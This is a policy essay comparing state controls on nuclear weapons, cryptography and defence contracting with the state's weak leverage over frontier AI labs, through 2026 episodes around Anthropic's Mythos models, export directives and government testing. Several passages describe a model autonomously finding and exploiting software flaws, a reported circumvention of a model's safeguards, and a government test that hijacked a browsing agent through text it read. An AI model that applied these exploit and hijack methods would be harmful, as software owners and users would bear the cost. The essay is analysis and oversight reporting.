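# Government and the frontier AI labs: partnership models and the case for a new relationship

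## How governments controlled earlier strategic technologies

A frontier lab is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The best-known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. All are in the private sector, and governments regulate them, buy from them and sometimes work with them as partners. Policymakers in Washington, London and Brussels are debating what form these relationships should take, because models that write software and summarize documents also have military, intelligence and cyber uses.

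A model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. To train one, a lab gathers text, code and images and runs a training program on many thousands of specialized chips, often for months. The program has the model predict the next piece of text, measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. It repeats this a huge number of times. Later rounds of training make the model better at following instructions or working through problems. Anyone who copies the finished weights has the model without having paid to train it.

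Release comes late in this sequence. Staff test the model during and after training, and often use it internally to write code or help with research before customers get access. The lab may then sell online access while keeping the weights private, publish the weights for anyone to download (an open-weight model), or never release the model. A model can therefore matter to a government well before the public hears of it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) studies how a state might run the development of AI that matches people at all cognitive work. It points out that even without a release, a thief could steal the weights of a model in internal use, or its own developers could misuse it.

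Private development is unusual for a technology of this strategic importance. Hastings-Woodhouse contrasts it with nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications, in which the state took a direct part. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds the internet and microprocessors, which it says were developed largely under the Department of Defense. Commercial firms designed the first microprocessors, so that example is overstated, but the state was directly involved in developing nuclear weapons. Many of the instruments the United States uses to control sensitive technology developed around nuclear weapons and the arms industry. They rely on quite different sources of government leverage, so they also differ in how far they could reach a company like OpenAI.

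### The Manhattan Project

American scientists first kept nuclear fission research secret without government involvement. According to *Security Classification of Information*, a history of American secrecy practice, the scientists who did the first US research on fission, most of them at universities, voluntarily restricted publication of their work. This was an extraordinary step for academics used to sharing results freely.

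The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, replaced that agreement with state ownership. The Army Corps of Engineers took charge in 1942 under General Leslie Groves. Congress funded the project, mostly without knowing what the money was for, and it had cost about $2 billion by the end of the war. The government acquired the land and owned the plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State, along with the enriched uranium and plutonium they produced.

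Companies and universities did most of the work of the Manhattan Project under government contracts. DuPont built and ran the Hanford reactors for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman ran plants at Oak Ridge, and the University of California managed the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. According to *Security Classification of Information*, this was the first time that secrecy controls in the United States covered many employees of private corporations, colleges and universities. Officers also divided the project into compartments, so that most workers knew only their own task.

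Knowledge of how to make a bomb was divided among scientists and company engineers, while the state held the money, the sites and the material. Congress kept this arrangement in peacetime through the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which gave a civilian Atomic Energy Commission control of the plants and the country's fissile material. Private firms could not own reactors until Congress rewrote the act in 1954, and even then they needed a licence. People invoke this history when they call for a "Manhattan Project" for AI.

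### Laboratories that the state owns and contractors run

The wartime division of labour continued after the war. Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore in California and Sandia in New Mexico remain central to the US nuclear deterrent, and they work for the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy. The federal government owns the land, buildings and equipment and provides most of the funding. At each lab, a contractor hires the staff and manages the work for a fee, and its contract requires it to follow the department's security and safety rules.

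The Department of Energy can replace the contractor that runs a laboratory and keep the laboratory. The University of California ran Los Alamos alone from 1943 until 2006, when a consortium that included the university and the engineering company Bechtel took over. Another consortium replaced it in 2018. The site and most of the workforce stayed the same both times. In this model, the scientists hold the knowledge, as they did in 1943. The government has control because it owns the site and the tools they need for their work, and decides who gets a clearance. The tools now include commercial AI. CSIS reports that Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer.

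### Classification

Classification is the legal marking of information as secret, with penalties for anyone who discloses it without authorization. For most subjects the rules come from the president. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) permits classification only where four conditions hold together:

1. An official with the authority to classify makes the decision.
2. The government owns or controls the information, or the information was produced by or for the government.
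3. The information falls into a listed category, such as weapons systems, intelligence activities, or scientific and technological matters relating to national security.
4. The official determines that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

The classification level depends on the expected damage: Confidential for "damage," Secret for "serious damage," and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave damage." The president, the vice president, and designated agency heads and officials decide, as can people to whom they delegate the authority in writing. If there is significant doubt about the need to classify information, the official must leave it unclassified. Basic scientific research stays open unless it clearly relates to national security.

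For a private company, the most important condition for classification is government ownership or control of the information. The order applies to firms mainly through contracts, licences and grants. A contractor who produces something that seems to need classification must protect it and promptly send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. The rules differ for a firm that uses its own money and no classified information. President Carter's 1978 order, quoted in the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), barred officials from classifying the product of non-government research that drew on no classified information unless the government acquired a proprietary interest in it. Under this system, officials and the people they authorise hold the knowledge, and the state can control it because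 the information was its own to begin with.

### Clearances for people and companies

Defence contractors need secret information to do their work, and the state gives them access to it through security clearances. Investigators examine a person's finances, criminal record, foreign contacts and similar matters, and an agency then decides whether to grant the clearance. Someone with a clearance signs a nondisclosure agreement and still sees only the material that the job requires.

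The company needs a clearance too. The National Industrial Security Program, dating from 1993, gives federal agencies common rules for clearing companies, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) applies them to most contractors. *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the responsible agency to determine first that access would meet a legitimate need of the US government or a foreign one. Under a companion rule, a company may not apply on its own behalf and needs a contracting agency or an already eligible company to sponsor it. The regulations also make a company under foreign ownership, control or influence ineligible until it has put adequate safeguards in place. In serious cases this can mean handing control of the classified business to a board of cleared US citizens.

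Clearance brings continuing duties. For example, DCSA (2026) tells each contractor to appoint a US-citizen employee to run a programme against insider threats, with real authority over it and a clearance as high as the facility's own. Inspectors check compliance. The congressional auditor GAO reported in April 2026 that DCSA had carried out over 4,600 security reviews in fiscal year 2025, with some 470 staff and a little over $160 million, and had documented 815 violations. These are breaches of the rules that could reasonably lead to the loss or compromise of classified information, whether or not any was actually lost or compromised.

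In this arrangement, the firm has its engineers' knowledge and its own designs, and the agency has the secrets it shares with the firm. The state controls the firm through the contract, because a company that loses its clearance loses its classified business.

### Restricted data

The Atomic Energy Act, by contrast, makes nuclear information secret because of its subject, whoever owns it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) repeats the act's definition of restricted data, which covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has removed from the category. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because new information within the definition counts as classified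 from the start, until the Department of Energy's director of classification decides how to treat it.

The director uses judgment in deciding what to classify, considering among other things whether knowledgeable observers already know the information, whether it would help a hostile state or terrorists build a weapon, and whether publishing it would benefit the public. If there is significant doubt about whether to classify something, the director must not classify it. Information about basic physics and civilian power reactors is presumed to be unclassified, but information about uranium enrichment technology is not.

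The Department of Energy may classify information that a company generated without a government contract. Only the secretary or deputy secretary can do so, in writing, and the department must then publish a notice. Secrecy News (2001), a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, traced these limits to a 1998 regulation, which the department adopted after public interest groups criticized the idea of privately generated restricted data.

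The Department of Energy (2001) issued the first such notice in June 2001, announcing that it had classified "certain elements" of a method for enriching uranium with lasers. An Australian company, Silex Systems, had been developing the method since 1992, and the American company USEC had bought the rights to evaluate and develop it in 1996. An official told Secrecy News that the classification process had been "non-adversarial" and that the owners would not contest the outcome.

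It is unclear how often the government has used this power. Few cases are known, and much of the evidence comes from officials' memories. Secrecy News called the Silex decision unique but later issued a correction. The department's director of classification remembered at least one other case, involving a similar laser technology, and a former director recalled that officials had also treated some of the laser fusion work of a private company, KMS Fusion, as classified in the early 1970s. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission told anyone working on isotope separation to notify it once a process had been shown to work.

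In the best-known fight over restricted data, the government went to court in 1979 to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb. Secrecy News notes that such disputes concerned information the government had already generated and classified, not new private inventions. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no higher court ruled on whether the "born secret" doctrine is constitutional.

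The statute alone gives the state control over restricted data, even if a private company's scientists hold all the knowledge. The state doesn't need a contract, a grant or a share in the property.

### Invention secrecy orders

Patent applicants have to describe their inventions in full, so the patent office sees a good deal of private technology before the public does. Defence agencies worry about the publication of these descriptions. The House Committee on Government Operations recounts the 1950 testimony of a Navy patent lawyer about a paint that kept ships' hulls clean. He said he could hand anyone a barrel of it and defy them to copy it in reasonable time, but they would find "the complete story" in a patent application.

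Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office sends the defence agencies privately owned applications that may bear on defence. If an agency head believes that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the agency requests a secrecy order, which the office must issue. The order holds back the patent and forbids the inventor to disclose the invention, and only the agency can have it lifted. The committee found in 1980 that no court had ever reviewed whether an order was appropriate, and that the defence agencies had delegated the decision to lower-ranking officials. The number of orders rose from 3,435 in mid-1951 to 6,149 at the end of 1958, then stayed between 4,100 and 5,100 for two decades. Many covered inventions that belonged to the government or its contractors.

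Inventors may claim compensation, but the committee called this right "more illusory than real". The Defense Department had received 29 claims since 1945 and had denied ten of them. That was about one claim for every thousand orders that the armed services' patent board had requested. Defence agencies argued that if the government was an inventor's only possible customer, the inventor lost nothing when the government chose not to buy.

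Here the private inventor holds the knowledge, and the government can control it because the inventor wants a patent. An inventor who publishes without applying for one gives up patent protection but avoids the act, and so does a company that keeps its method as a trade secret.

### Export controls

Export controls govern where technology goes. A US company may develop, own and use a controlled technology at home, but it needs a licence to send it to certain countries or buyers. The State Department licenses weapons and military technical data under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976. The Commerce Department licenses dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Both systems cover blueprints, software and know-how as well as hardware. An engineer in California may need a licence to show controlled technical data to a foreign colleague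 in the same office, because the rules treat this as an export to the colleague's country. The rules generally do not cover published information.

Encryption shows how such controls work on a commercial product. Until the end of 1996, the State Department treated strong encryption software as a munition, and American companies sold strong versions at home and weaker ones abroad. Responsibility then moved to the Commerce Department, which relaxed the rules substantially in 2000. Throughout this period, software firms and academic cryptographers knew how to build strong encryption. The government could refuse export licences, backed by criminal penalties, but this power applied only when the software crossed the border or went to a foreign customer.

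### Five questions for comparing arrangements

These instruments combine funding, ownership, contracts and legislation in different proportions, and any arrangement between a government and a frontier lab does the same. Five questions help compare them: who pays, who owns the model, who may inspect it, who may halt a release, and who decides its military and intelligence use. In the older cases, the questions apply to the weapon or the design instead of the model.

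| | Manhattan Project | Cleared defence contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Congress, through the Army's budget | The agency, for work it orders; the firm, for its own research |
| Who owns the technology? | The federal government | The government owns the equipment it buys; the firm usually keeps its patents |
| Who may inspect it? | The Army, at every site | DCSA for security, the contracting agency for performance |
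| Who may halt a release? | The Army, and above it the president | The agency for classified work; the State or Commerce Department for exports |
| Who decides military use? | The president | The government, as buyer |

The federal government controlled the Manhattan Project, and the people who knew the most about it had little formal say. In July 1945 some 70 scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory signed a petition, drafted by the physicist Leo Szilard, against using the bomb on Japan unless Japan had first heard the terms of surrender and refused them. It did not reach President Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima. The one outside check was the Quebec Agreement of 1943, which required the United States to get British consent before using the bomb against a third country. Britain gave its consent in July 1945. The government also controlled the release of information about the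 project. The Army commissioned the first public account, the Smyth Report, and Truman approved its publication days after the bombs fell.

The government's control over a defense contractor varies across the contractor's business. When the government pays for a design, it normally gets broad rights to use the technical data and a licence to any patents. Its rights are much narrower when the firm pays. DCSA inspects how the firm protects classified information, but has no general mandate over its commercial laboratories. The firm can sell a purely civilian product without the Defense Department's permission if the product needs no export licence. A missile manufacturer ordinarily has no say in where the armed forces fire its missiles, though it can decide beforehand whether to bid for the contract.

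## Why the older instruments do not reach the frontier labs

A frontier lab spends its investors' money, employs its own staff and keeps its discoveries on servers it owns or rents. Most of the powers governments hold over defence technology generally apply only when the state has paid for the work, owns the result or has hired the company. Export controls are a partial exception. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used them to take two AI models off the market within hours.

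### Money

The Manhattan Project cost $2 billion over some four years, or about $36 billion in 2026 dollars, as consumer prices have risen roughly eighteenfold since 1945. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to invest $725 billion in 2026 alone, about twenty times as much (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). Some of that money will go on warehouses and other things unrelated to AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing from these firms, so adding the labs' own bills would count many data centres twice.

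The gap is smaller relative to the size of the economy. The bomb cost a little under 1 percent of one wartime year's output, while the four companies' planned spending is a little over 2 percent of America's output in 2026.

The federal government's published budgets for AI research and development came to roughly $3 billion a year in the mid-2020s, excluding classified work. The government spends even less on testing. In *After Mythos*, a policy memo on AI and national security, Rosen and Covino ask Congress for at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. Two former White House officials, Buchanan and Collins (2025), point out in *The AI Grand Bargain* that private capital took over because AI had paying customers early on, which nuclear weapons and space flight did not.

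General Groves could tell DuPont what to build because the Army was paying for it. No official is in that position with a frontier lab, and a threat to stop buying is weaker against a lab than against a missile manufacturer. The Pentagon moved to cut off Anthropic in February 2026, labelling the company a "supply chain risk". That spring Anthropic was considering investment offers that valued it at more than $900 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*.

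### Classification

Suppose a lab discovers a training method that gets twice the performance from the same chips, or finds in testing that its new model can plan an attack on a power grid. The government can't classify either finding under Executive Order 13526, even though an official might well conclude that publishing it would damage national security, because the lab did the work for itself and owns the result. The lab can publish the finding, sell it or keep it as a trade secret.

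Officials can classify some of a lab's work by contracting for it. If a company builds a special version of a model for an intelligence agency, the agency can classify what it paid for. If government testers probe a model with secret hacking techniques, they can classify results that would reveal the techniques. Neither arrangement lets the government classify what the lab already knew.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the London defence think tank RUSI, describes an executive order from early June 2026 that creates a voluntary preview in which the government sees certain advanced models before anyone else outside the company. A classified threshold determines which models qualify. The government could classify the threshold because it wrote it, but the models themselves remain commercial products.

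Restricted data is the exception. If a commercial model wrote out a workable warhead design, the text would probably fall within the Atomic Energy Act's definition, but a method for breaking into a bank's servers would not. Congress has passed no equivalent for AI, and one would be hard to draft. Nuclear law can be written around particular materials and devices, whereas a model uses the same skill to attack software and to repair it. Such a law would also raise the free speech question that the *Progressive* case left open in 1979.

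Invention secrecy orders offer even less, since a lab can protect its weights and training methods without ever applying for a patent.

### Clearances

The labs developed as ordinary technology companies, and most of their employees have never needed a clearance. Many could not get one, because the United States normally clears only its own citizens. A Georgetown University study that Buchanan and Collins cite found that 70 percent of top US-based AI researchers between 2010 and 2021 were born abroad. Some have since become citizens, so fewer than 70 percent are ineligible, but investigators also scrutinize an applicant's foreign relatives and contacts.

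Classification limits what officials can tell a lab. An intelligence agency might learn that a foreign service has broken into a supplier's network. It can brief the few executives who hold clearances, but they are not allowed to pass the details to the engineers who would fix the problem. The agency can also prepare an unclassified version, but this takes time and leaves out whatever would expose its source. Rosen and Covino propose dedicated channels for sending threat information to industry quickly, and a reserve of outside experts whom the government has cleared in advance.

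Clearances also give the state little control over a lab that doesn't want them. Unlike a defence contractor, such a lab has no classified business to lose, and DCSA has no reason to inspect it.

### Export controls

Export controls apply regardless of who funded or owns a technology, so they are the most likely of the older instruments to reach a private lab. Until 2026 the government applied them to AI almost entirely through chips. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced processors, which only a few companies can design or make and which must physically cross a border to reach a foreign buyer. Since 2022 exporters have needed a licence to ship the most advanced types to China, though the second Trump administration has loosened the limits. Chip controls can slow a foreign rival, but they do not limit what a lab in San Francisco trains or whom it serves.

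Model weights are the other obvious target for export controls. The Biden administration added the weights of some advanced models to the control list in January 2025, and the Trump administration rescinded the rule that May. Even that rule would have missed most foreign use. As the law professor Alan Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), when a company offers a model online, the weights never leave its servers. A customer in Paris sends a question and gets an answer, and export law has not traditionally covered this kind of foreign use of American software. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the controls to remote use of controlled technology.

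Because published material is exempt, the controls also do little to restrict an open-weight model once its developer has posted it. Even without the weights, a rival can learn from a model by sending it an enormous number of questions and training a new model on the answers. This is called distillation, and Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign labs of doing it.

### Claude Mythos Preview

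On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it did not plan to make generally available. The company had developed it as a general-purpose model and then found that it was exceptionally good at breaking into software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claims that within weeks the model found thousands of serious zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's own developers), including some in every major operating system and web browser.

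*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's security researchers used the model to search for security flaws. They put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a flaw. The model read the code, looked for possible flaws and ran the program to test them. If it found one, it wrote a report with a demonstration. Another copy of the model then filtered out trivial findings. One set of a thousand runs, which cost under $20,000 in total, found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The bug would have let anyone who could connect to a machine running OpenBSD crash that machine.

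The improvement was larger in writing exploits, the code an attacker needs to make use of a flaw. The researchers gave their models flaws from one version of the Firefox browser. Anthropic's next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

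Carlini and colleagues say they did not train the model for this. The ability came with general improvements in coding and reasoning. That complicates any control based on a list of sensitive technologies, because officials would have had little reason to list a coding assistant until someone had tested it.

Outsiders could check few of these claims at first. More than 99 percent of the flaws still had no fix, so Anthropic withheld the details. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) did run its own tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73 percent of UK AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step takeover of a corporate network, which UK AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. It succeeded in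 three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

The simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so UK AISI could not say whether it would get into a well-defended system. The model also failed to complete a second simulation built around industrial equipment.

Some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Compiling all the public evidence on Mythos Preview’s cyber abilities* recounts their argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and launched without causing a catastrophe. This is a good reason to doubt that Mythos Preview was uniquely dangerous, but it makes the problem harder for governments, because two companies had reached roughly the same level and each had decided for itself whether to release its model to the public.

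Anthropic decided to launch Project Glasswing, which gave the model to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. They were meant to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had a comparable tool. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use, more than Rosen and Covino want Congress to spend on CAISI in a year. The Next Web quotes a company statement saying, "We are not confident that everybody should have access right now."

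Parts of the US government had to ask for access to Anthropic's Mythos like everyone else. In mid-April, agencies were asking the White House budget office whether they could use the model while the White House and Anthropic discussed terms, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Days later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that access varied by agency. CAISI was reportedly testing the model. The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications and is part of the Pentagon, was using it despite the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks, had received a briefing but not the model. Anonymous sources later told Reuters that CISA was using it too, according to CPO Magazine's *Inside Sources Claim CISA is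 Using Mythos to Find Security Vulnerabilities*.

The White House also tried to influence who else got access to Mythos. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) reports that the administration objected when Anthropic proposed giving access to about 120 companies. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* adds that officials believed Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. On 2 June, Anthropic went ahead with a larger expansion after what it called several weeks of close collaboration with partners and the US government. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organizations, based in more than 15 countries.

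Until then foreign governments had been in a weaker position. All eleven launch partners were American, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic's New AI Model Sets Off Global Alarms*. Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, said in April that all relevant institutions should have the technology, partly to avoid distorting competition (Bloomberg, *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says*, 2026). The European Central Bank asked banks how they were preparing for AI-powered attacks, according to The Next Web. Central banks can supervise banks but cannot order an American software company to supply them with the technology.

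Anthropic offered the European Union access in early June, after weeks of negotiation. The EU lost that access within days because Washington intervened, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

### The June directive

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the Mythos class with safeguards against cyber misuse, to the general public. A smaller group received Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of the safeguards removed. Late on Friday 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, including those employed by Anthropic. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

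The two sides gave different accounts of the reason. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that a trusted partner had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had seen only a narrow technique, which exposed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find.

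Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export and takes effect immediately, without public notice. Officials have sent such letters fairly regularly to block chip-related sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the letter as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

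The law probably does not extend this far. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains the main difficulty. Sharing technology with a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if someone releases the technology or its source code to them, and a Fable user sees neither the weights nor the code. Commerce itself said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. Commerce could argue that distillation makes access equivalent to a transfer. But its rules on foreigners in the United States exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The letter also applied to foreigners from all countries, though it cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China.

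Rozenshtein considers the legal basis at least plausible. Some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology, for example if they helped someone build a cyberweapon. That argument better supports limiting dangerous answers than banning all foreign use, unless Anthropic's filters were inadequate, which was the point in dispute.

Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, before any court had settled the matter. Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

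So the older instruments can reach a lab, at least when the government is willing to act first and argue about the law later. But the directive was crude. It covered foreigners, and Americans lost access to the models only because Anthropic couldn't tell the two groups apart. A lab that checked citizenship could have kept serving its American customers. The directive also didn't stop Anthropic from training a successor or give the government the right to inspect one. Rozenshtein adds that barring foreign employees could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried officials.

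It also alarmed allies. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, reported that some Europeans saw it as confirmation that Washington had a "kill switch" for technology they relied on. RUSI warns that such restrictions encourage other countries to build their own models or turn to open-weight ones, including China's.

### Is any of this new?

Other technologies with military uses spread through private companies before AI did. Companies have long made DNA to order, for example, and in 2002 researchers at Stony Brook University in New York assembled a working poliovirus from mail-order fragments. In 2010 the US government issued voluntary guidance asking suppliers to screen their orders and customers, and many of the large suppliers follow it.

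Commercial imaging satellites are a weaker example, since their makers built on decades of military work and still sell heavily to governments. Congress also passed a law requiring American operators to hold a federal licence, which lets the government restrict what they photograph in a crisis. When the war in Afghanistan began in 2001, the Pentagon's mapping agency bought exclusive rights to one company's pictures of the country instead of relying on this power.

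Cryptography is the closest precedent. Until the 1970s the NSA and its foreign counterparts had the field largely to themselves. In 1976 *New Directions in Cryptography*, by Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford, showed how two strangers could agree on a secret key over an open line. The NSA tried the instruments it had, and in 1978 it obtained secrecy orders against a cipher device invented by a University of Wisconsin computer scientist and a voice scrambler invented by a private group. The government withdrew both orders after public protest. In the early 1980s the agency settled for asking academics to show it their papers voluntarily before publication.

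By the 1990s an ordinary computer could run encryption that the NSA would struggle to break. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip as a compromise for telephones. The chip would encrypt calls with a strong, secret NSA algorithm, and two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key. Investigators with legal authority could combine the halves and listen. Manufacturers did not have to use the chip, but officials hoped that government purchases would make it the standard.

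In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way around the eavesdropping feature. Each call carried a block of data that identified the key investigators needed, and the receiving chip accepted the block if a 16-bit checksum was correct. Because such a checksum has only 65,536 possible values, a user could try random blocks until one passed. The call would still be encrypted, but the block would no longer identify the key. Few people outside the government bought the chip, and the plan faded away.

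The export rules lasted longer. The weaker software that American companies sold abroad typically used 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher broke one from Netscape's web browser in about eight days, using computers at several institutions. By then, stronger software was already available abroad. Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, had given away an encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and then dropped the case without charges.

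The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to publish his own encryption code. In 1999 a federal appeals panel agreed that the export rules unconstitutionally restrained speech. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules in 2000, before the court ruled again.

This history suggests that governments have faced something like frontier AI before. Private researchers held knowledge that the state wanted to contain, and classification, secrecy orders and export controls all failed to do so for long. The results were tolerable because police and intelligence agencies found other ways to get information, such as ordering companies to hand over data or breaking into the devices at either end of a conversation.

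Other parts of the comparison with cryptography support the argument for novelty. The state never lost its own expertise in cryptography. The NSA employed many mathematicians, and its British counterpart, GCHQ, discovered the central idea of public-key cryptography before Diffie and Hellman did. By contrast, there is no public sign that any US agency has built a model to match the labs' best, and in April 2026 several agencies were asking Anthropic for its model. The risks also differ, because encryption mainly protects its user, whereas a model that writes exploits can attack other people's systems.

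Governments have one advantage with AI that they did not have with encryption. PGP could run on a home computer, and prosecutors had no way to recall the copies, whereas Fable 5 ran on servers that Anthropic could switch off in an evening. That advantage lasts only while a few companies hold such models and keep the weights private. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other developers to have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months. If one of them published its weights, a letter from the Commerce Department could not recall the copies.

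## The case for voluntary cooperation

The directive that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026 was an exception to American policy. Since 2023, under Presidents Biden and Trump, the federal government has mostly relied on voluntary agreements that frontier labs can leave. The labs let government scientists test their models, sometimes before release, and promise to manage the risks themselves. Supporters say officials can learn what they need this way without slowing the companies that gave the United States its lead. By December 2026 the arrangement consisted of testing agreements with five companies, an executive order, a one-page accord and a task force whose report was not due until early 2027.

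### The testing agreements

In August 2024 the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up inside the Commerce Department, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to each company's major new models before and after release. The Trump administration turned the institute into CAISI in 2025 and later renegotiated both agreements to reflect its own priorities, as MeriTalk reported. On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but not with Meta.

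As far as anyone has disclosed, the government doesn't get a copy of the weights. Its testers usually send questions and tasks to a model running on the company's own servers. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), developers may supply models with reduced or removed safeguards for these tests. A finished product refuses many dangerous requests. If it refuses to explain how to make a virus more contagious, the tester learns that the safeguard worked that time, but not whether the model could have given a useful answer. A version without safeguards shows what someone could do with stolen weights, or after finding a way around the refusals.

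The early tests were fairly simple. In December 2024 the American institute and its British counterpart published their results for OpenAI's o1. The American institute gave the model 40 publicly available hacking challenges, and it solved 45 percent, compared with 35 percent for the best model the institute had tested before.

A test in 2025 was more useful to the company. CAISI staff examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses the web and operates a computer for the user, and found two previously unknown security flaws. OpenAI's engineers at first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. CAISI then combined the flaws with a trick that hijacks the agent through text it reads while working. The combined attack succeeded about half the time, and could let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites they were logged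 into. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

CAISI said in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. It has published only a small share of these evaluations.

CAISI cannot make a company hand over a model or delay a release because of what it finds, and a lab can choose to end the tests. The centre also receives only $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

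### The June order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The voluntary preview that RUSI described works in four steps:

1. The NSA and other agencies build a classified set of tests that measure how well a model can carry out cyber operations.
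2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on reaches the threshold. The NSA director decides, after consulting other officials. A model above the threshold is a "covered frontier model."
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners."
4. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. They get early access so that they can secure critical infrastructure.

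The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the government should see the model well before the public does. If Anthropic had taken part in such a scheme in April, the NSA could have examined Mythos Preview before Apple and JPMorganChase received it, and agencies would not have had to ask for it afterwards. But "up to 30 days" sets no minimum. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, according to Politico, as cited by SiliconANGLE (2026).

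The threshold concerns only cyber capability, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be "covered." The order also makes CAISI less central and does not name it. The Commerce Department, represented by the head of its standards institute, is only one of several bodies that the lead agencies must consult.

Much of the rest of the order deals with defence. Officials must help civilian agencies, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cyber agency CISA must set up a clearinghouse, which companies can join voluntarily, to check newly found software flaws and coordinate repairs. If models find thousands of flaws, someone has to decide which to fix first. The order also tells the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who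 use AI to break into computers. NSPM-11, a separate national security memorandum from the president, includes terms on the government's use of AI for surveillance.

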